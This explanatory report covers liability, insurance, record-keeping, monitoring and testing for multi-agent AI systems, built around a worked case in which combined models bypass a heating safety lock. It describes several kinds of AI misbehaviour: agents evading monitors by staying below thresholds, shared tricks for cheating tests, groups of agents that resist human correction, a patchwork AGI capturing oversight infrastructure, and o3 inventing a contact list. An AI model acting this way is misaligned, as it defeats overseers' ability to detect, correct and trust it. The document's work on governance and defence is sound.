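The two best-known US state laws on advanced AI also define the models they cover by training computation, with a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models (broad models that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing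 catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that met the same $10^{26}$ threshold and a cost test of $100 million in computation, as well as cheaper models trained on their outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The act is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

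B's, C's and D's models, at $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations each, would fall under the EU's strictest model rules but neither of these state laws. Their combined total is above $10^{26}$, but neither law adds up the operations of models that a system merely calls. A wouldn't be covered even if all three models were far larger, because it didn't train them.

California's treatment of fine-tuning is less clear-cut than the EU's one-third rule. California's threshold includes the original training of a model that a developer later modifies. If A built its orchestrator by fine-tuning an open model whose training had already used more than $10^{26}$ operations, A might therefore count as a frontier developer after a little extra training.

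California's law mentions combinations only to limit its scope. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. The definition also covers only risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. One scalded tenant is far below that threshold, although the developer of a covered model might still have to report the accident as a loss of control that injured someone. Neither law gives the tenant a right to sue.

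### Component suppliers in American product liability

The tenant would have to rely on ordinary state law. Many state courts follow or draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under its rule for components, a supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective.

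As in the EU, this protects the maker of a sound, general-purpose part that someone else combines badly. If B only sold access to its model, the tenant would have to show that the model itself was defective. If B's engineers had helped A design how the models share work, B could be liable for the combination too. Technical advice alone doesn't usually count as substantial participation, but it isn't clear how much joint design or testing is enough.

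In the United States, a supplier reduces its legal risk by staying out of the integration, which could discourage the cooperation that a combined system needs. Article 25 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, will require model suppliers to give technical help to the provider of a high-risk system.

American courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The judge also let the family pursue claims against Google as the supplier of a component, the language model behind the chatbot. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether either was liable.

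If a court treated A's system as a product, the tenant could argue that its design was defective or that A should have warned E. Either way, the tenant could sue E for negligence. Many states have limited a claimant's right to collect the full amount from one of several liable companies.

The table shows how these rules apply to the worked case, assuming that A's system reached the EU market after the directive's start date.

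| Company | EU AI Act | EU product liability | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (orchestrator) | Now: transparency duties. From December 2027: high-risk duties for the whole system, unless A clearly excluded such uses. **Unsettled:** whether the orchestrator is also a general-purpose model. | Pays if the system was defective, even without fault. **Unsettled:** whether A could show that nobody could have discovered the defect. | No duties under the California and New York laws unless it trained or modified a frontier model. May be liable for a defective design or a missing warning. **Unsettled:** whether the system is a product. |
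| B, C and D (models) | Now: documentation for A, and systemic-risk duties. From December 2027: written agreements with the system's provider. **Unsettled:** how far they must assess combinations that others build. | Each pays only if its own model was defective and made the system defective. **Unsettled:** when a model is defective because of what it does with others. | No duties under the two state laws at this level of computation. Liable for a defective model, or if they substantially took part in the integration. **Unsettled:** how much participation is enough. |
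| E (heating company) | Now: few duties for this use. From December 2027: a deployer's duties, such as human oversight, or all of a provider's duties if it changed the system's purpose. **Unsettled:** whether it would need agreements with B, C and D. | Usually not liable as a manufacturer, but may be liable under national law. | May be liable for negligence. |

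## Proposals for responsibility and testing when capability belongs to the whole

In the hot-water case, an orchestrator and three models got past a safety lock and scalded a tenant, although no model had got past such a lock in its developer's tests. The accident depended on every component, but no company planned it and perhaps none foresaw it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a name Dennis Thompson coined in 1980 for the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a decision that many officials contributed to.

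Responsibility for AI agents is divided among participants, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that none of them has a complete view of the risks. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses the term "responsibility void" for the extreme case, in which a group ought to answer for an outcome that no member intended. Four proposals would settle who answers for such harm, and others aim to find dangerous combinations before they hurt anyone.

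### The company that assembles the system

The simplest rule makes the assembler responsible for everything the system does. In the worked case, A chose and connected the models and, unlike B, C and D, could have tested the combined system on a spare controller. A would pay the tenant in full, and the tenant would not have to find out which model did what. A would also have a reason to prevent the next accident, for example by putting the temperature limit where the software cannot change it.

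How strict this rule should be is still disputed. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the question is whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Under the stricter version, A would pay even if no test could have revealed the danger. Srinivasan (2026) notes that a California law in force since January 2026 would prevent A from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously.

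A may have less control than the rule assumes. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that an orchestrator has formal authority over the other agents but sees little of their reasoning. If B updates its model overnight, A is responsible for behaviour it has never observed. A can address some of this by requiring fixed versions or advance notice in its contracts. A more serious objection is that there is no assembler to sue if agents find one another through a directory, as they might in a patchwork AGI.

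### The makers of the components

The component makers could instead share the cost, each according to its contribution. D knows its model better than A does and could train it to refuse to write code that bypasses a safety lock. Having to pay for part of the damage would give D a reason to train it that way.

Someone then has to measure the contributions. The usual legal test asks whether the harm would have happened without a given component. Here it would not have happened without B's model, or C's, or D's, so each maker would be fully responsible and the shares would add up to 300%. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain or loss, avoids this. It adds the components one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each one the average of the harm it adds:

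$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the harm that a set of components $S$ causes without the others, $\pi$ is one of the $n!$ orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in that order. Suppose two components are harmless alone but together cause $100,000 of damage.

| Order | Harm added by the first component | Harm added by the second component |
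|---|---|---|
| First, then second | $0 | $100,000 |
| Second, then first | $100,000 | $0 |
| Average | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Each receives half. In the worked case, the harm required A's orchestrator and all three models, so each of the four receives a quarter. Oddly, this means A could reduce its share by using more suppliers. If it had split the same job among five models, all of them necessary, its share would have fallen to a sixth.

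The shares also depend on which components could have replaced one another. If B's and C's models could each have done both of the first two steps, either one would have been enough. Their shares would then drop to about 8% each, while A's and D's would each rise to 42%.

When the harm is a matter of probability, the same method works with rates. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to lung cancer, which affected 0.12% of people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos and 4.51% of those exposed to both. Smoking adds 0.83 percentage points if it comes first and 3.84 if it comes after asbestos. The average, 2.34 points, is 52% of the total risk of 4.51%, and this is smoking's share. Asbestos's share is 46%, and the rest is the risk people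 would have faced with neither exposure.

A developer could measure the same four rates for a pair of models by running the system many times with each model present or absent, which no doctor can do with a patient. But the results depend on what the developer puts in the missing model's place. If it is left empty, the system may stop and make every model look essential, while substituting a competitor's model may make none of them look essential. Luo and colleagues also assume that neither factor ever prevents the harm, which would be false of a model that sometimes blocks a dangerous command.

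An equal causal share need not mean equal fault. Finding a page in a manual is ordinary help, and B had little reason to expect harm from it. D might have trained its model to flag requests for code that runs a maintenance command on a locked controller. If A had seen the system get past a lock in testing and sold it anyway, A would be far more at fault than B. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists the relevant considerations, all familiar from negligence law: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability, and whether someone departed from the task they had taken on.

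*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) combines cause and fault in one calculation. It gives each party a weight, and the weighted Shapley value then matches the two steps that American law recommends, dividing damage first by causation and then by responsibility. If A has a weight of 3 and B, C and D each have a weight of 1, A pays half and the others pay a sixth each. In an earlier paper, *How to Share Joint Liability* (2013), Dehez and Ferey call a division acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, given the damage each group could have caused. When the harm requires every component, any division passes that test, so a judge has only fault as a basis for choosing one.

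The main objection to charging the makers is that they can't foresee every combination. Thousands of systems may use B's model. If B had to pay for a quarter of the damage whenever one of them went wrong, it might block harmless uses such as reading manuals, or stop selling to companies that build orchestrators. Weighting the shares by fault would remove most of this unfairness, but in the worked case it would also move most of the cost back to A.

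### The collective as a legal unit

Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from corporate law. When a company causes harm, a court can hold it liable without deciding which employee was to blame. A court could likewise treat the orchestrator and the three models as a single defendant. This would make the whole system, which has the capability, responsible even if nobody can trace the cause. That matters because a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end, as *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns.

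But a group of AI models, unlike a company, has no money, registered address or directors. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that AI agents can't own property, so liability has to pass to a person or company that the law recognises. In the worked case, the tenant would win a judgment against a defendant with no money to pay it, unless the law had made A, B, C and D put up money beforehand. Those companies might welcome the arrangement, since it could cap their losses. Membership of the collective would also be unclear if A's system calls B's model today and a competitor's tomorrow.

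A bond could supply the money. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit assets before it takes on a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. This would help when an agent is reckless, but the tenant would get nothing from the bond if every model had done its own step reasonably.

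### A shared insurance pool

With an insurance pool, the tenant wouldn't have to show that anyone was negligent. A, B, C, D and perhaps E would pay premiums, and the pool would compensate the tenant once it was clear that the system had caused the injury. Tomašev and colleagues recommend insurance because responsibility for collective decisions is hard to establish.

Companies may be less careful when a pool pays for their accidents. The economist Bruno Deffains makes this point in an introduction to a reissue of Ferey and Dehez's paper, where he discusses how some American courts divide damages by market share when they can't tell whose product hurt someone. He says this rule insures victims but is far from guaranteeing the best prevention. Tomašev and colleagues propose a partial solution, which is to charge riskier agents more and refuse to insure those without adequate controls. To set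 such premiums, insurers would need to know how risky particular combinations are, and hardly anyone has measured this.

Correlated failures are a bigger problem. Suppose 10,000 buildings use A's system, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that costs $100,000. If the accidents are independent, the pool will pay for about ten a year on average, at a cost of $1 million, and $2 million will almost always be enough. If instead a model update causes an accident in every building at once, on average once in 1,000 years, the average annual cost is still $1 million, but the pool must pay $1 billion in a single year. Anderson gives reasons to expect such events, because many agents share an environment and one feature of it could make them all misbehave together.

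These schemes can work together. A could pay the tenant, recover money from any maker that was at fault, and carry insurance in case it goes bankrupt. For systems with a known assembler, this combination seems better than any of the four schemes alone. Where there is no assembler, everything depends on finding out whose agents took part.

### Identities and records

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives three reasons why nobody may be able to say which agent caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but the decisive step hard to find. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better records help with the first two problems. In the third case, which is closest to the hot-water accident,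 records can only show which agents took part.

Even that requires each agent to have an identity traceable to someone who can pay. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent an unforgeable cryptographic identifier and let it into the market only after verifying its legal owner. The same would apply to agents that other agents create. Reid and colleagues add that identifiers should distinguish individual copies of an agent. Otherwise a record might show that one of 50 identical agents sent a command, but not which one.

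The technical standards for this exist, but no widely trusted body issues the identities on the open internet. An agent running on someone's own computer may have no identity, and one owner may have thousands. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. An agent with many identities can vouch for itself, and one that causes harm can return under a new name.

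The records also have to be hard to alter. Tomašev and colleagues propose a ledger to which agents can only add entries. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it. If A later changed the record of what it asked D's model to write, the code in the next entry would no longer match, and anyone could detect the change. When several companies are involved, Reid and colleagues would have each sign the record of its own agents' actions. A company that has signed a record can't later deny vouching for it, though the record could still be false.

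A useful log also records where information came from. In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent searching for the list created an empty file named after it, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although people kept telling them there was no list. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, which would have shown that this file was empty and unsupported.

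Dividing the blame requires more than logs. Calculating Shapley values for the worked case requires establishing what each of 16 possible sets of components would have done. With 20 components there are more than a million sets, and each set needs repeated runs because model outputs are partly random. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a shortcut for losses that spread through a network, but it relies on the structure of that problem. Forecasting hubs have an easier job because they can drop one forecast and recalculate the median.

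### Watching a network for jumps in ability

Tomašev and colleagues combine these measures in a four-layer plan: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Agents would trade in a controlled market where every connection to the outside world passes through a checkpoint. Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop activity when it rises abnormally fast.

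Of the layers, monitoring is aimed most directly at patchwork AGI. Software would look for stable clusters of agents and for sudden jumps in the collective's problem-solving ability, especially jumps that coincided with agents gathering resources and coordinating more closely. The market could then isolate those agents or limit their computing power.

Suppose the agents in a network, tested separately, solve 40% of a set of hard tasks between them, and the whole network solves 42%. If the network's score rises to 70% in a week while the separate results stay the same, something about how the agents work together has changed. It could be a new collective ability or, since cheating spreads between agents, a shared trick for passing the test. The scores alone don't show which, so an alarm based on them can only prompt an investigation.

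Agents may also learn to stay just below a known threshold. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep the triggers secret and change them, as financial auditors do. They also want the layers to fail for different reasons from one another, since monitors with the same blind spots would miss the same events. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch.

Someone has to run the directory, the ledger and the circuit breakers, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture this central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They recommend several independent overseers, which would make capture harder but could slow the response to a sudden jump. They don't offer a full solution, and many of their measures have yet to be developed in practice. According to Reid and colleagues,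 the infrastructure for this kind of monitoring does not exist on the open internet.

### Testing the assembly

The case for testing whole systems begins with the logical point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Anderson mentions a formal result of this kind, in which agents that each accept human correction form a group that does not accept it.

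*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5. One was trained on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which in the experiment required moving left. The two models then controlled cars on a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind. They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the fine-tuning. Testing each model on its own country's rules would probably have found nothing wrong. The simulation was very simple, but it shows that specialisation itself can create a failure.

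Small errors can also build up along a chain. When Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. More dangerously, narrow systems that separately plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals could together design harmful compounds, which is far beyond what any of them does alone. Hammond and colleagues conclude that tests for dangerous capabilities must account for other agents.

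In August 2026, Anderson found almost no multi-agent tests in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. The exceptions were some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

### Too many combinations to test

The practical objection is that nobody could test every combination. One hundred models can form 161,700 groups of three. To be 95% confident that a group fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Testing all the groups to that standard would take about 485 million runs, and changing an instruction, a tool or the order of the steps would require more. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the cost can become prohibitive, and that today's simplified simulations differ greatly from real use.

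Much of the objection no longer applies when a company tests only what it sells. A could run its one orchestrator and three models together on a spare controller with the lock switched on. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence grows. Testers can also introduce faults where components meet, such as a corrupted result, a delayed reply or a missing agent, and see whether the system contains the damage. This covers whole classes of failure without testing every group of models, though it can miss an unexpected ability that appears when everything works.

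A system that will meet other companies' agents is harder to test. A company can simulate those agents, for instance with copies of its own, but the results are only as good as its guesses about how the others behave. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that companies sharing a platform test their agents together in a common environment. Companies may not want to reveal unfinished products to competitors, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help coordinate such tests, for example through AI safety institutes.

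None of these replies works well for agents that meet strangers on the open internet, where the mix of agents keeps changing and some may hide what they can do. Tests can confirm that an ability exists but can't prove that an uncooperative agent lacks one. A patchwork AGI that nobody planned could well form in such a network, and the monitoring would have to detect abilities that testing before release could not.
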